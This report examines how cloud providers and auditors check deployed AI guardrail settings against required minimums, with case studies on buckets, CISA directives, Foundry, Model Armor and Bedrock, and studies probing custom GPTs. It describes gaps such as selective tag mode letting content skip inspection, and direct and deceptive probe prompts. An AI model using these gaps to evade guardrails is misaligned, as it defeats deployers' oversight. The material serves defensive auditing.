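Eiers and colleagues say that the mistaken permission made the policy more permissive by almost an order of magnitude, but their counts imply an increase of about 25 percent. The other 22 new actions, which AWS kept, multiplied the count by more than 10⁶⁶. Removing the action DescribeJob instead of the mistaken one would have left the total at 2.22 × 10²⁰⁵, so the count did distinguish the mistake from at least one other new action. But an auditor who compared only the totals would have seen an enormous jump after the expansion and little improvement after the correction. The count weights all requests equally, regardless of harm, just as Wool's totals weighted all firewall errors equally, regardless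 of seriousness.

Developers often grant broad permissions to save effort. *Permissions on the Loose* (2026) looks at applications made of many small functions that the platform runs on demand. Developers can write a separate permission policy for each function, as recommended, or one policy that all the functions share. Separate policies become harder to reason about as the number of functions grows, and some developers choose the shared policy and accept the risk. AI deployers who give every agent the same full set of tools may be making a similar choice.

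### How many buckets were public

Outsiders can't get a list of customers' buckets from AWS, but they can guess bucket names, which form part of a web address, and see which buckets respond. In an early scan, the security company Rapid7 found that 1,951 of 12,328 buckets were public, or about 16 percent. According to ITPro's *AWS S3 problems*, the public buckets held some 126 billion files. About 60 percent of the files were images, many of which the owners may have wanted to publish, but the rest included spreadsheets of personal data and program code containing database passwords.

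In *There's a Hole in that Bucket!*, Continella, Polino and colleagues (2018) carried out a larger analysis of misconfigured buckets and showed that records of internet address lookups can reveal some bucket names that nobody would guess. In *Stratosphere*, Cable and colleagues (2021) went further by training a system on leaked bucket names to predict new ones, much as password crackers predict passwords. According to *Using Honeybuckets to Characterize Cloud Storage Scanning in the Wild* (2023), both teams found thousands of public buckets with sensitive data, including private encryption keys and national defence documents.

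Stratosphere found 2.7 times more public buckets than earlier techniques and 5.8 times more misconfigured ones, which Cable and colleagues define as buckets that anyone could write to and delete from. Because the second increase was about twice as large, buckets with less obvious names seem to have been misconfigured more often than those with easily guessed names, perhaps because their owners relied on the name to keep people out. The share of misconfigured buckets in a scan depends on how the researchers searched, so none of these figures is a reliable estimate for AWS as a whole.

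AWS first tried to persuade its customers. After a breach exposed the data of millions of customers of the publisher Dow Jones, AWS emailed the administrator of every account with a public bucket, according to AusCERT, an Australian security organisation. AWS asked them to review their public buckets but acknowledged that some, such as those behind public websites, are public for good reason.

AWS introduced Block Public Access in 2018 and made it the default for buckets created through its website. Buckets created with scripts or templates didn't get the same protection until 2023. The new default applied in every region by 27 April 2023, according to an update to AWS's *Heads-Up*. Customers can still turn it off for a particular bucket.

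Like Check Point's safer firewall defaults, the safer default for buckets did little for older configurations. An auditor who finds a public bucket created in 2024 knows that someone chose to open it, but one created in 2020 may be public because of a choice made before the default changed, and its owner may have left the company. It is hard to tell how much the new default reduced exposure without a count of public buckets by creation date.

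### The US government's required baselines

Scans from outside depend on guesswork, but a government can order its own agencies to report their settings. CISA did this for civilian agencies in December 2024 with Binding Operational Directive 25-01, which closely follows the posture-management loop. Agencies had to list their cloud tenants (the separate environments in which they use a cloud service) by 21 February 2025. They then had to deploy CISA's assessment tools by 25 April and begin continuous reporting, and implement every mandatory setting by 20 June.

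At first the directive covered only Microsoft 365. Its baselines use "shall" for mandatory policies and "should" for recommended ones, which agencies may decline. Agencies must also meet the mandatory policies in any new tenant before it receives permission to operate. A baseline drops out of the directive automatically if CISA doesn't update it for a year.

CISA prefers to run the scans itself, with access that each agency grants to its tenant. An agency can also host the scans and send CISA the results automatically, or run the tool by hand and upload a file every quarter. Manual scans are less reliable for an audit because an agency can fix its settings just before the quarterly upload and loosen them afterwards.

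The directive lets a senior official in each agency accept the risk of not meeting a mandatory policy if operations require it, but the agency must explain the deviation in its report. An agency whose Microsoft licence lacks a required security feature can use another company's product or report a deviation instead of buying a more expensive licence.

In October 2026, CISA changed ScubaGear to request settings directly from Microsoft's programming interfaces, which CISA says makes the checks faster (Zorz 2026, *CISA updates ScubaGear and ScubaGoggles, and says Microsoft 365 checks get faster*). CISA has also written baselines for Google's office software, including one for Gmail that NIST, the US standards agency, lists with a date of July 2026.

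The inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security found that 88 of 102 agencies had not implemented all the mandatory policies by the June 2025 deadline. Starks (2026) reports in *Watchdog finds most agencies failed to meet CISA cloud security orders* that 78 agencies still fell short in February 2026. The missing settings included basic ones such as requiring a second proof of identity at login and blocking outdated login methods.

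The inspector general wrote that compliance "had not improved", although by these counts the number of compliant agencies rose from 14 to 24. The measure is strict, since an agency that misses one mandatory policy counts the same as one that misses all of them. Even so, three-quarters of agencies had not finished eight months after the deadline, despite having free tools, written instructions and a legal duty to act.

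The inspector general blamed CISA's lack of power to enforce its directives. The directive is nominally compulsory, but CISA can't force an agency to change a setting. AWS's security team is in a stronger position with its own colleagues, because their employer can insist that they close their tickets. But for years AWS mostly gave its customers warnings and tools. A provider that finds a dangerous setting needs to know which of these relationships it has with the deployer before it can expect a fix.

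### Unlisted resources, too many findings and breaches

A scan covers only the systems in the inventory. Inspectors found that the Environmental Protection Agency lacked a complete and accurate inventory of its information systems, according to FedScoop's *EPA watchdog finds lack of IT systems inventory, software asset management data*. In November 2025, the Office of Personnel Management, which handles federal employment, was still developing its software inventory after cancelling the project meant to support it, according to its inspectors (OPM OIG, 2025). The office had also set secure configurations for most but not all of its systems, so it had nothing to compare the other systems' settings with.

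Agencies can also exclude a known tenant from the results by marking it as outside the directive's scope on CISA's inventory form. CISA then doesn't use that tenant's data to judge compliance. This makes sense for a test system, but if an agency wrongly marked a tenant in real use as out of scope, the results would omit it.

Lists can be wrong as well as incomplete. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed CISA's wider programme for monitoring agency networks. Seven agencies told GAO that poor data forced their staff to correct reports by hand, according to Executive Gov. GAO asked CISA to fix the data and issue new guidance on tracking cloud resources. In June 2026, GAO also told the State Department, the Department of Veterans Affairs and the Small Business Administration to fully implement continuous monitoring, as Edwards (2026)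 reports in *GAO Offers Recommendations to Strengthen Federal Cloud Security Practices*.

Even a complete list can produce more findings than anyone can handle. A hypothetical company with 20,000 buckets and 25 required settings for each would run 500,000 checks. If 2 percent failed, it would have 10,000 findings, and a team that closed 50 a day would need 200 working days to clear them, even if no new ones appeared. But if 6,000 of the failures came from one template, applying a corrected template could close all of those together. Grouping findings by cause helps more than ranking them one by one. Sending each finding to the resource's owner, as AWS does internally, spreads the work, though it relies on every resource having an owner who responds.

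The hardest objection to answer is that an organisation can pass its checks and still suffer a breach. CISA justifies its directive partly by citing recent incidents in which badly configured cloud controls led to compromises. Those incidents are a good reason to fix settings, but they don't show how many breaches a required baseline prevents. No one appears to have published a comparison of breach rates between agencies that met the baselines and agencies that didn't. Such a comparison would be hard to interpret anyway, because well-run agencies may be better at both compliance and security in general, and may also discover more of their breaches.

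The Capital One breach shows how a narrow check can miss a problem. The attacker used a role that had permission to read the buckets, so a scan for publicly readable buckets might have found nothing wrong. An auditor could have caught the problem by comparing the role's permissions with the ones it needed, if someone had recorded which ones those were.

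## Checking guardrail settings against a required minimum

Most cloud benchmarks consist of yes-or-no checks, such as whether the public can read a storage bucket. Many guardrail settings vary by degree, and a deployer may be strict about one kind of content and loose about another. Before software can check thousands of configurations against a minimum, someone has to define what makes one configuration stricter than another. Microsoft, Google and Amazon have each built a way to apply a minimum, but they differ widely in how they treat a deployment that falls short.

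### When one configuration is stricter than another

Configuration A is at least as strict as configuration B only if it is at least as strict on every control. On Microsoft Foundry, Low is the strictest filter threshold and High is the loosest. "Annotate only" counts the same as "Off" because neither blocks anything. A missing control also counts as off.

Other kinds of control need their own ordering. One blocklist is at least as strict as another if it contains every entry on the other. An agent's list of permitted tools works the opposite way, since each extra tool gives the agent more freedom. Thresholds from different platforms may not be comparable. Microsoft's are based on the severity of the content, while Google's are based on the classifier's confidence that the content is harmful. A company that uses both platforms therefore needs a separate minimum for each.

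Many pairs of configurations have no ranking. Suppose a combat game and a sexual-health service set these thresholds for the model's answers:

| Filter on answers | Required minimum | Combat game | Sexual-health service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violence | Medium | High | Low |
| Sexual content | Medium | Low | High |
| Hate | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Self-harm | Medium | Medium | Medium |

The game is looser on violence and stricter on sexual content, so neither product is at least as strict as the other on every filter. In AWS's Zelkova, two access policies with this relationship are "incomparable." Each product fails the minimum on one filter.

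A single score would hide those failures. If High earns one point, Medium two and Low three, the minimum scores 2 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 8. The game scores 1 + 3 + 2 + 2 = 8, and the health service also scores 8, so a rule requiring at least 8 points would pass both.

Even if the filters are weighted by importance, a strict setting on one can make up for weak settings on the others. Suppose self-harm counts four times as much as each of the other filters, so the minimum scores 4 × 2 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 14. A product with self-harm at Low and the other three filters at High scores 4 × 3 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 15, so it passes even though three of its four filters are below the minimum. A weighted score could help an auditor decide which failures to deal with first, but it shouldn't determine which products pass.

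Two configurations often can't be ranked because each is stricter than the other on at least one filter. Microsoft's four harm categories apply to both prompts and answers, which gives eight thresholds. With three levels open to every customer, there are 3⁸ = 6,561 possible configurations. If someone picks two at random, the chance that the first is at least as strict as the second is 2/3 on any one filter and (2/3)⁸, or about 4 percent, on all eight. The chance is the same in the other direction, so about 92 percent of random pairs can't be ranked. The true share is probably much lower, because real deployers don't choose at random and those that keep the defaults all have the same configuration.

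Comparing each deployment with one minimum always shows either that it passes or which controls it fails. An auditor rarely needs to rank every deployment against every other one.

### Microsoft Foundry flags weak filters

In Foundry, a customer sets the minimum by creating a guardrail policy. An administrator chooses controls such as content filters and prompt shields, which Microsoft describes as the minimum settings a model deployment needs to comply. The policy can cover a subscription, an Azure account unit that may hold many projects, or a resource group within a subscription.

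Azure Policy, Microsoft's general tool for checking cloud settings, then scans the deployments. According to Microsoft, a new policy takes up to 30 minutes to appear in the portal, and results arrive only after the scan, which takes longer when it covers more resources. The portal marks a failing deployment "Violations detected", and an administrator can select it to compare its guardrail settings with the policy's requirements.

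A button labelled "Fix now" opens the deployment's settings, but a person still has to change them. Microsoft also advertises bulk remediation of many deployments. A deployment subject to several policies may appear in the list once for each, so correcting one mismatch doesn't necessarily make it compliant.

If a subscription has no guardrail policy, Foundry has no minimum to check its deployments against, so it reports no violations. For this situation, Foundry has a separate page where users can sort all their deployments by setting and find disabled filters, or whole subscriptions without content filtering. That page takes longer to read than a list of violations, but it can reveal that nobody set a minimum.

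In March 2026, the four built-in Azure policies on content filtering offered only two effects, Audit and Disabled, according to Microsoft, although the company also writes that customers can use guardrail policies to "mandate" minimum controls. Audit records a mismatch but leaves the deployment running. The built-in policy on approved models has a third option, Deny, which blocks a deployment that breaks the rule. A company using the built-in policies could therefore stop its staff from deploying an unapproved model, but could only flag an approved model deployed with weak filters.

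All four filter policies were in preview, so Microsoft may add Deny later. Customers can also write their own policy definitions, possibly including one that denies weak filters. But a Deny policy would not fix old deployments, because Microsoft explains that Azure Policy can deny new or updated resources but only marks existing ones as non-compliant.

The check also applies to model deployments, but an agent or a single request can override a deployment's guardrails. A product can therefore run below the minimum even when its model deployment passes. To catch this, an auditor would also have to compare the agents' guardrails with the minimum and find out which guardrails the deployer's code specifies in its requests.

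Foundry's guardrails don't cover audio models such as Whisper, which transcribes speech, or agents that a customer built elsewhere and only registered in Foundry. A control can also appear in an agent's guardrail and do nothing. Microsoft gives the example of the groundedness check, which tests whether an answer agrees with the documents supplied to the model. As of June 2026, it worked for models but not for agents. Software that only compared lists of controls would still record the check as on.

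### Google lets a project replace the minimum

Model Armor is Google Cloud's service for screening prompts and responses. It stores guardrail settings in reusable templates, and Google calls the minimum for those templates a floor setting. A customer can set a floor for its whole organisation, a folder of projects or one project.

Google Cloud's *Configure floor settings* describes two uses for a floor, template conformance and inline enforcement. In template conformance, Model Armor compares each new or edited template with the floor and blocks it from being saved if it is less strict. This stops a weak setting before it takes effect, which Microsoft's audit policies don't do. In inline enforcement, Model Armor applies a project's floor directly to requests to Google's Gemini models, including requests that don't specify a template.

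Because Model Armor refuses only new and edited templates, a template that is older than the floor can remain below it. Google reports such templates as high-severity findings, but only to customers on the Premium or Enterprise tier of Security Command Center, its security monitoring service. Google's sample finding contains these mismatches:

| Filter | Floor setting | Template |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | Low confidence and above | Medium confidence and above |
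| Harassment | Medium confidence and above | High confidence only |
| Prompt injection and jailbreaks | Low confidence and above | High confidence only |
| Malicious web links | On | Off |

The template is below the floor on all four filters, although Google's explanation mentions only the web links. A finding in this form shows the template's owner exactly what to change. The severity rating is less useful because, according to Google, every floor violation is rated high. A template that is one step too loose on harassment would therefore rank the same as one that has no jailbreak filter.

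A larger weakness is that a lower-level floor takes precedence over a higher one. A project's administrator can choose "Custom", which overrides any inherited floor, or "Disable", which removes it. In Google's example, a folder requires the web-link filter and a project inside it requires the jailbreak filter. Google lists the jailbreak filter, but not the web-link filter, as a requirement for the project's templates.

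A company can't assume that an organisation-wide floor applies in every project. Google Cloud wrote in May 2026 that floor settings help prevent developers from compromising security standards. The settings can do this only if developers lack permission to edit the floor in their own projects. An auditor should check who has that permission and what the floor is in each project.

Inline enforcement also has weak points, since a customer can turn it on without blocking requests or being able to see the results. According to Google Cloud's *Integrate Model Armor with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform*, when a customer turns it on from the command line, the default mode inspects requests without blocking them, and the customer must also enable logging to see the results.

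A template named in a request also overrides the floor. New templates must meet the floor, but if an older template falls below it, Google describes only a finding, not a ban on using the template. A developer could apparently name a template that predates the floor and get its looser settings. Google's list of violations covers missing filters and weak thresholds, but not whether a template blocks content or only inspects it, so an auditor should check that setting separately.

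Model Armor can let requests through unscreened even when its settings are correct. This happens when the service is unreachable, has an internal error or isn't available in the region. Letting requests through may be reasonable for a shop's product search, where an outage would be worse than an occasional bad answer. It is harder to justify for a children's toy, and an auditor who reads only the thresholds would miss this behavior.

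Floors also apply to only some of Google's services. In March 2026, Google Cloud listed inline floor enforcement for Gemini models, but not for streamed answers. Enforcement was also in preview for Google's own MCP servers, which connect models to tools through the Model Context Protocol. Other integrations depended on templates. For example, when an application calls Model Armor directly, Model Armor only reports what it detects, and the application's own code must do any blocking.

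The covered services have gaps too. The Gemini integration doesn't screen uploaded documents such as PDFs. In Gemini Enterprise, Google's assistant for workplaces, Model Armor screens agents employees make with the built-in designer but not an organisation's custom agents, according to Google Cloud's *Integrate Model Armor with Gemini Enterprise*. Template conformance doesn't check Sensitive Data Protection settings, which control the detection of information such as personal data.

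### Amazon adds a guardrail instead of comparing

Amazon Bedrock applies both the required minimum and a team's own settings, so it doesn't need to compare them. AWS made this feature, which it calls cross-account safeguards, generally available on 3 April 2026. Large AWS customers often group many accounts into an organisation under one management account. An administrator creates a guardrail in the management account and saves a numbered version, which member accounts can't modify. The administrator then names that version in a policy and attaches the policy to the whole organisation, a unit within it or a single account.

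From then on, Bedrock applies the guardrail to model calls from those accounts. An account can also have its own guardrail, and a request can name another. According to AWS's *Apply cross-account safeguards with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails enforcements* (2026), published during the feature's preview, all three apply and the most restrictive setting takes effect. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces general availability of cross-account safeguards* (2026) confirms that the general release kept this principle of combining guardrails.

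If the organisation's guardrail is strict on violence and a team's is strict on sexual content, the team's product gets both strict filters. The result is at least as strict as each guardrail, even when neither is stricter than the other in every category. A team can add restrictions but can't remove the organisation's. Foundry and Google Cloud, by contrast, both let a looser setting at a lower level replace a stricter one above it.

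Under this design, a team's loose guardrail isn't a violation, so AWS has no mismatch to report. The product is safer, but the auditor loses a clue about which teams wanted fewer restrictions. A team with a good reason for looser settings can't get them by changing its own guardrail. The organisation has to arrange it, for instance by attaching a policy with a different guardrail to that team's account.

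The protection depends on how the administrator writes the policy. Each guardrail belongs to one AWS region, so an organisation needs a separate guardrail and policy entry for every region its teams use. If the policy covers only Virginia, the organisation's guardrail won't apply to calls in Frankfurt. The policy can also exclude particular models, and a model on both the included and excluded lists is excluded. The organisation's guardrail can't contain Automated Reasoning checks, an AWS feature that tests answers against formal rules.

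Tags create another gap. Bedrock lets an application tag the parts of a request that it wants a guardrail to examine, which saves money when some of the text is already known to be safe. In *comprehensive* mode, the default, the organisation's guardrail ignores the tags and examines everything. In *selective* mode it follows the tags, so an application could tag one harmless sentence in a user's message and keep the rest from being examined. If the system prompt has no tags, selective mode skips all of it.

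An administrator who copied either of two AWS examples without reading the explanation would have left a gap in the required minimum. The sample policy in *Amazon Bedrock policies* uses selective mode for system prompts. The sample in the preview instructions honoured tags, although the sentence above it recommended ignoring them to stop member accounts from bypassing the guardrail.

If the policy contains an incorrect guardrail identifier, every Bedrock call from the affected accounts fails, which is a far more severe response than Google's to an outage. People would notice quickly, but the failure could take down many products at once, so AWS advises customers to start with a few accounts.

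AWS told customers in its launch announcement, *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails supports cross-account safeguards with centralized control and management*, that their security teams no longer need to verify each account's configuration independently. Its instructions still recommend checking the effective policy, the combined policy that applies to an account, for representative accounts after every change. An auditor can use software to request the effective policy for every account and see which regions, models and tags the organisation's minimum leaves out.

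### How exceptions accumulate

Companies sometimes have good reasons to let a product fall below a minimum, so they need a way to grant exceptions. In Foundry, an administrator can exempt a single deployment or, if the policy covers a subscription, a whole resource group. Microsoft suggests exceptions for test environments and for legacy deployments that can't meet new requirements. But Check Point's upgrades and Amazon's bucket defaults both left insecure settings in place on older systems, so an auditor may most need to examine legacy deployments.

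Azure Policy can leave out a resource through an exclusion or an exemption. According to Microsoft, it doesn't evaluate or count excluded resources, but exempt ones stay visible in reports for tracking. Microsoft recommends exclusions for permanently leaving out something broad, such as a test environment, and exemptions for narrower or temporary cases. Microsoft doesn't specify in its instructions for guardrail policies which of the two a Foundry exception creates, so an auditor should look for both.

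An exemption is categorised as either "mitigated", which means that the company meets the policy's aim in another way, or "waiver", which means that it temporarily accepts the shortfall. According to Microsoft, the record can also include who asked for the exemption, who approved it and when it ends, but all of these are optional. A waiver with no end date can therefore last indefinitely. If there is an end date, Azure stops applying the exemption on that date but keeps the record, so auditors can still read it.

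Exemptions also improve a company's compliance percentage. Leaving aside some rarer states, Azure Policy calculates it like this:

compliance = (compliant + exempt) / (compliant + exempt + non-compliant)

Suppose 150 of a company's 200 deployments meet the minimum, a compliance rate of 75 percent. If the company exempts 10 failing deployments each quarter and counts them as compliant, after a year the rate is 190/200, or 95 percent, even though no filter has changed. Excluding those 40 deployments from the total instead would make the rate 150/160, or about 94 percent. An auditor who receives only the percentage should ask how many deployments the company exempted or excluded.

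Summaries can hide exemptions in another way. When Azure Policy combines the results of several policies, "compliant" outranks "exempt", so a deployment that meets nine policies and is exempt from a tenth appears as compliant. This happens even if the exemption is for the self-harm filter.

Amazon's and Google's systems allow exceptions with even less explanation. The list of excluded models in a Bedrock policy has no field for a reason or an end date. On Google Cloud, an administrator can disable an inherited floor just by selecting the option and saving. A company that uses either system would need its own register of exceptions, with an owner, a reason and a review date for each.

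### One minimum and three products

A hypothetical company runs three products on Foundry: a maths tutor for children, a crisis line and a diet coach. It requires the prompt shield and a Medium threshold on all four harm filters, for both prompts and answers.

| Control | Company minimum | Maths tutor | Crisis line | Diet coach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm filter on prompts | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
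| Self-harm filter on answers | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Other harm filters | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Prompt shield | On | On | On | On |
| Result | | Passes | Fails on one control | Passes |

The maths tutor's harm filters are all stricter than the required minimum. They may block some innocent questions, but children rarely need to discuss violence or self-harm to learn maths.

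The crisis line fails the check because its self-harm filter for prompts is set to High, which lets patients describe suicidal thoughts. The finding is correct, but the company should excuse it because the service needs this setting.

A Foundry exception removes a deployment from all of the policy's requirements. If all the controls are in one policy, exempting the crisis line because of its prompt filter also ends the check on its other filters. Someone could later loosen the filter on its answers, and the policy wouldn't report it. A better solution is to take the crisis line out of the general policy and give it its own, with High for self-harm prompts and Medium for everything else. The company would then have a minimum that suits the service and would still find out if its settings fell below it.

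The diet coach passes on every control, but the deployer has used the system prompt to instruct the model to praise any fast, however long, and to suggest ways of eating less to anyone who asks. As with the toy, a Medium threshold lets instructions for drastic weight loss through. The model might still refuse some requests despite these instructions.

The diet coach is probably the most dangerous of the three, even though the strictness ordering ranks it as safer than the crisis line because it is equal on most controls and stricter on one. The comparison of thresholds was accurate, but it left out the setting that causes the harm.

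Foundry's harm filters are unlikely to catch a dangerous system prompt directly. Microsoft says that in a chat they check the user's latest message and the model's answer for the four categories, and it doesn't list the system prompt among the text they check. Amazon's comprehensive mode does send system prompts through the organisation's guardrail, which could catch one that openly asks for dangerous content.

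A content filter looks for harmful text, so it can miss an instruction that leads to harm without containing any. The diet coach's owner could replace the prompt with a vague instruction like "support every goal the user sets", which is harmless in a language app but dangerous for a user with an eating disorder. The filter could also wrongly flag a crisis line's system prompt that lists signs of self-harm so that the model can recognise them.

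The company could require a threshold of Low for self-harm answers in any product that gives advice on food or weight. This would be a sensible minimum for the diet coach, but someone has to know what the product does before choosing that minimum. The threshold would also help only if the classifier recognised the advice as harmful. To judge the system prompt, the company would have to read it alongside a description of the product's users and then test how the finished product behaves.

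Microsoft warns that "compliant" in Azure Policy's reports on security standards refers only to the policies themselves, which may cover just part of a standard. Likewise, a compliant result for the diet coach means only that its filters meet the company's thresholds.

### Whose accounts these tools check

All three systems help a customer govern its own accounts. Microsoft limits a guardrail policy to a subscription or resource group. It describes Foundry's control plane, the management interface that contains these tools, as a product for enterprise administrators and AI developers. Google's floors apply within a customer's organisation, and Amazon's policies start from a customer's management account. These systems suit a bank with 300 AI deployments and a central security team that can set rules for the other teams.

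Checks against a required minimum are much less useful to a toy maker with one product. The person who chose the product's filters may also be the one who would write the minimum. If they think the default is strict enough for children, they will write a minimum that the default passes or write none, and no one above them in the company will correct them.

A hosting platform could run the same comparison across all its customers, because it stores their filter settings. The three companies' documentation for these tools doesn't describe such a check. They may run one without publishing it, but there is no public evidence of how often they do so or what they find. Microsoft says it monitors Azure OpenAI across customers for content or behaviour that may violate its terms. It uses this monitoring to detect misuse, so a product with weak filters could go unnoticed until someone exploited them.

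Microsoft's approval rule imposes one minimum, a threshold of High, on nearly every deployer. It limits the settings deployers can choose, so Microsoft doesn't have to look for violations afterwards. But the same minimum applies to a crisis line and a toy, and it would let the toy produce content of medium severity.

If a platform sets a single minimum for all its customers and makes it strict enough for toys, it will flag every crisis line and many security firms, and will have to process thousands of exceptions. If the minimum is loose enough for crisis lines, dangerous toys will pass. The platform could set different minimums for different uses, as a company can for its own products, but it would first need reliable information about what each deployment is for and who uses it.

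## Testing what deployed products do

An auditor could discover the hypothetical diet coach's dangerous advice without reading its system prompt, by asking it about fasting as a customer might. Engineers call this black-box testing because the tester sees only a product's inputs and outputs.

An auditor has to test the finished product, because testing its filters alone would reveal less. *POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 guardrail models on examples that broke rules taken from more than 150 real policies. In education, where the rules cover matters such as cheating and student privacy, Microsoft's Azure Content Safety caught fewer than 2 percent of the violations and Amazon's Bedrock Guardrail caught about 44 percent. But a tutoring product that uses one of these filters might still refuse requests the filter misses.

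### From a written rule to a verdict

In *Towards Safer Chatbots*, Rodriguez, Seymour and colleagues (2025) automated this kind of test for custom GPTs, which are chatbots that people make from OpenAI's ChatGPT by adding instructions, documents and connections to outside services. Builders can publish them in OpenAI's GPT Store, which lets users chat with a GPT but doesn't show them its instructions.

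The test starts with a rule, and OpenAI's rules were short. One was "We don't allow GPTs dedicated to fostering romantic companionship." Rodriguez and colleagues expanded it into four criteria. A GPT must not present itself as a romantic partner, engage in romantic role-play, encourage emotional dependency, or keep using affectionate language that frames it as a partner. General dating advice was still allowed. They also expanded OpenAI's rules against academic dishonesty and against compromising other people's privacy, and used the privacy rule to test cybersecurity GPTs.

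This step can change the results. OpenAI's rule covers GPTs *dedicated* to companionship, but the test criteria forbid any romantic role-play. A general chatbot that plays along with one such request would fail the test, though it arguably doesn't break the rule. Rodriguez and colleagues accept that OpenAI has the final say on what its rule means.

Next, OpenAI's GPT-4o model read each GPT's title and description and wrote ten probe prompts for it, five direct and five deceptive. A direct prompt asks openly for something the rule forbids, such as steps for building a tool that monitors someone online without their consent. A deceptive prompt hides the request in a story, such as one about a character who impersonates a bank.

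The main study used only the direct prompts, partly because people couldn't agree on how to judge answers to the deceptive ones. Three of the researchers independently labelled 30 answers, half of them to deceptive prompts. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, their agreement was 0.826 for direct prompts and 0.126 for deceptive ones. Checking a machine's judgment of, for example, a story about a con artist requires people to agree on whether the story breaks the rule.

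OpenAI offered no programming interface for custom GPTs, so software typed the prompts into the ChatGPT website and saved the answers. The software paused whenever it reached the limit of 50 messages in three hours. At that rate, sending five prompts to each of 782 GPTs takes almost ten days from one account.

GPT-4o also served as the model judge, meaning a language model that decides whether a response breaks a rule. It read each prompt and answer alongside the criteria, then returned a yes-or-no verdict and a short reason. A GPT passed only if all five answers complied. This suits an auditor who wants to know whether a product can produce forbidden content, but it doesn't measure how often the product does so, because a GPT with one bad answer gets the same verdict as a GPT with five.

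### Results for 782 custom GPTs

Rodriguez and colleagues searched the store for words connected with each rule and collected 821 GPTs. They dropped 19 that had no description and 20 that ran into technical failures, which left 782.

| Group | Some of the search words | GPTs with at least one violation |
|---|---|---|
| Romance | girlfriend, romantic, sex | 98.0% |
| Academic | homework, exam, research | About two-thirds |
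| Cybersecurity | hacking, code, coding | 7.4% |
| All three | | 58.7% (459 of 782) |

The overall figure depends on how many GPTs of each kind the search returned, so the rates for each kind are more useful. The cybersecurity rate may be low partly because search words like "coding" also return ordinary programming assistants. A GPT's popularity, measured by its number of chats, was almost unrelated to whether it passed.

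Some failures depended on small changes in wording. One cybersecurity GPT gave technical help with a monitoring tool for network administration, refused when told that the target hadn't consented, and helped again when the request left out consent. In the academic group, a widely used GPT advertised as a tool for querying and summarising documents wrote a complete university essay on request.

Rodriguez and colleagues spent $10.06 on model fees for the whole evaluation, which they put at $0.0125 per GPT. They estimate that five minutes of manual review per GPT would cost about $1.25 in wages, a hundred times as much. The $0.0125 excludes the work of building the software and checking its results. But at that rate, model fees for 100,000 products would be $1,250, which is unlikely to stop an auditor.

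### Comparing each product with its base model

A failed test doesn't show whether the builder or the provider caused the failure. To find out, Rodriguez and colleagues sent the same prompts to ChatGPT running GPT-4, without the builders' additions. This worked for 688 of the 782 sets of five prompts.

| | GPT-4 passed | GPT-4 failed |
|---|---|---|
| Custom GPT passed | 292 | 14 |
| Custom GPT failed | 34 | 348 |

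The two verdicts matched for 640 of the 688 sets, or 93 percent, and a rerun on GPT-4o gave nearly the same result. In the 348 cases where both failed, the forbidden answers didn't depend on anything the builder added, and OpenAI could fix many of them at once by changing the model. In the 34 cases where only the custom GPT failed, the builder's instructions, documents or connections are the likely cause, so the finding should go to the builder. In the other 14 mismatches, the builder's additions may have made the product stricter.

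Some of these 48 differences are probably due to chance, because a model can answer the same prompt differently on another run and the judge can make mistakes. Chance should produce roughly as many differences in each direction, so the gap between 34 and 14 is a better measure of the builders' effect than the 34 alone. That gap is 20 sets, or about 3 percent of the total. Testing each custom GPT twice would have shown how many verdicts change by chance.

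The comparison can still hide a builder's contribution when both products fail. Several romance GPTs acted as a partner or linked to outside services that advertised similar chatbots. The base models did neither, but a base model that broke the criteria in one answer out of five also counts as a failure, so the table shows the same result for both. An auditor could see the difference by comparing the number and severity of the violations. A shared failure also doesn't excuse the builder, since someone who publishes a virtual girlfriend presumably wants the behaviour that the base model allows.

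OpenAI has since replaced both models, so the rates don't describe current products. The method still applies and takes little effort for a provider, which can run the same probe prompts on the plain model and exclude the failures that every deployer inherits from it. Without that step, all 382 custom GPTs that failed would appear to have failed because their builders were careless.

### Searching for products that advertise misuse

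*GPTRACKER* (Shen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) covered far more of the store by examining how GPTs were advertised. Every two weeks from March 2024, its software searched for each of the 10,000 most common English words and recorded the GPTs it found. By late October it had recorded 755,297.

The researchers had a small version of GPT-4o read each GPT's name, description and suggested opening questions, then score the risk that the GPT broke any of 11 rules based on OpenAI's policies. They repeated this three times and averaged the scores. Two of the researchers then reviewed the 3,166 highest-scoring GPTs and kept those they both considered misused. This left 2,051 GPTs from 1,634 builders, most often misused for illegal activity, fraud or economic harm such as gambling.

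The reviewers disagreed about roughly one case in seven. Some GPTs had alarming names like "Poison Maker" but harmless opening questions, while others imitated real or fictional criminals, perhaps only for entertainment. The researchers also checked 120 randomly chosen GPTs that the model had cleared and found no misuse, but a sample that small can't rule out thousands of missed cases.

Shen and colleagues estimated that 2,051 GPTs, or 0.27 percent of those in a broad crawl of the store, openly advertised misuse. Rodriguez and colleagues searched for GPTs on three risky subjects, asked each one for forbidden content, and found violations in 58.7 percent. Both figures can be right because they measure different things. A document assistant that writes an essay on request would fail the Rodriguez test, but its name and description would not place it among the 2,051.

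A text search also misses a GPT if its builder hides what it is for. Shen and colleagues found some of these GPTs by scanning the web addresses builders had attached to their profiles. They identified 50 malicious addresses linked to 446 GPTs. Three builders had listed an address that security scanners rated safe but that redirected visitors to a malicious one.

The researchers also tested how misused GPTs behaved, but only those that came with opening questions written by their builders. They estimated that sending even one prompt to every GPT in the store would have taken four to six years under OpenAI's message limits. They sent the opening questions to 1,314 GPTs and recorded whether each answered or refused, and which tools it used.

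| Type of misuse | Answered, no tools | Answered, OpenAI's built-in tools | Answered, external API |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illegal activity | 77% | 82% | 100% |
| Pornography | 78% | 79% | 100% |
| Fraud | 59% | 72% | 67% |
| Economic harm | 77% | 92% | 64% |

An external API connects a GPT to an outside service and can bring in material that the model would not have written. One GPT, for example, displayed listings from a Japanese adult video site. Shen and colleagues emphasise the rise from 77 to 100 percent for illegal activity, but the external API column is based on only 49 conversations with 22 GPTs. The answers about illegal activity were also slightly less harmful on average when an API was involved. The researchers attribute the lower rates for fraud and economic harm mainly to failed connections. The GPTs also received different questions, so the table can't isolate the effect of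 the tools.

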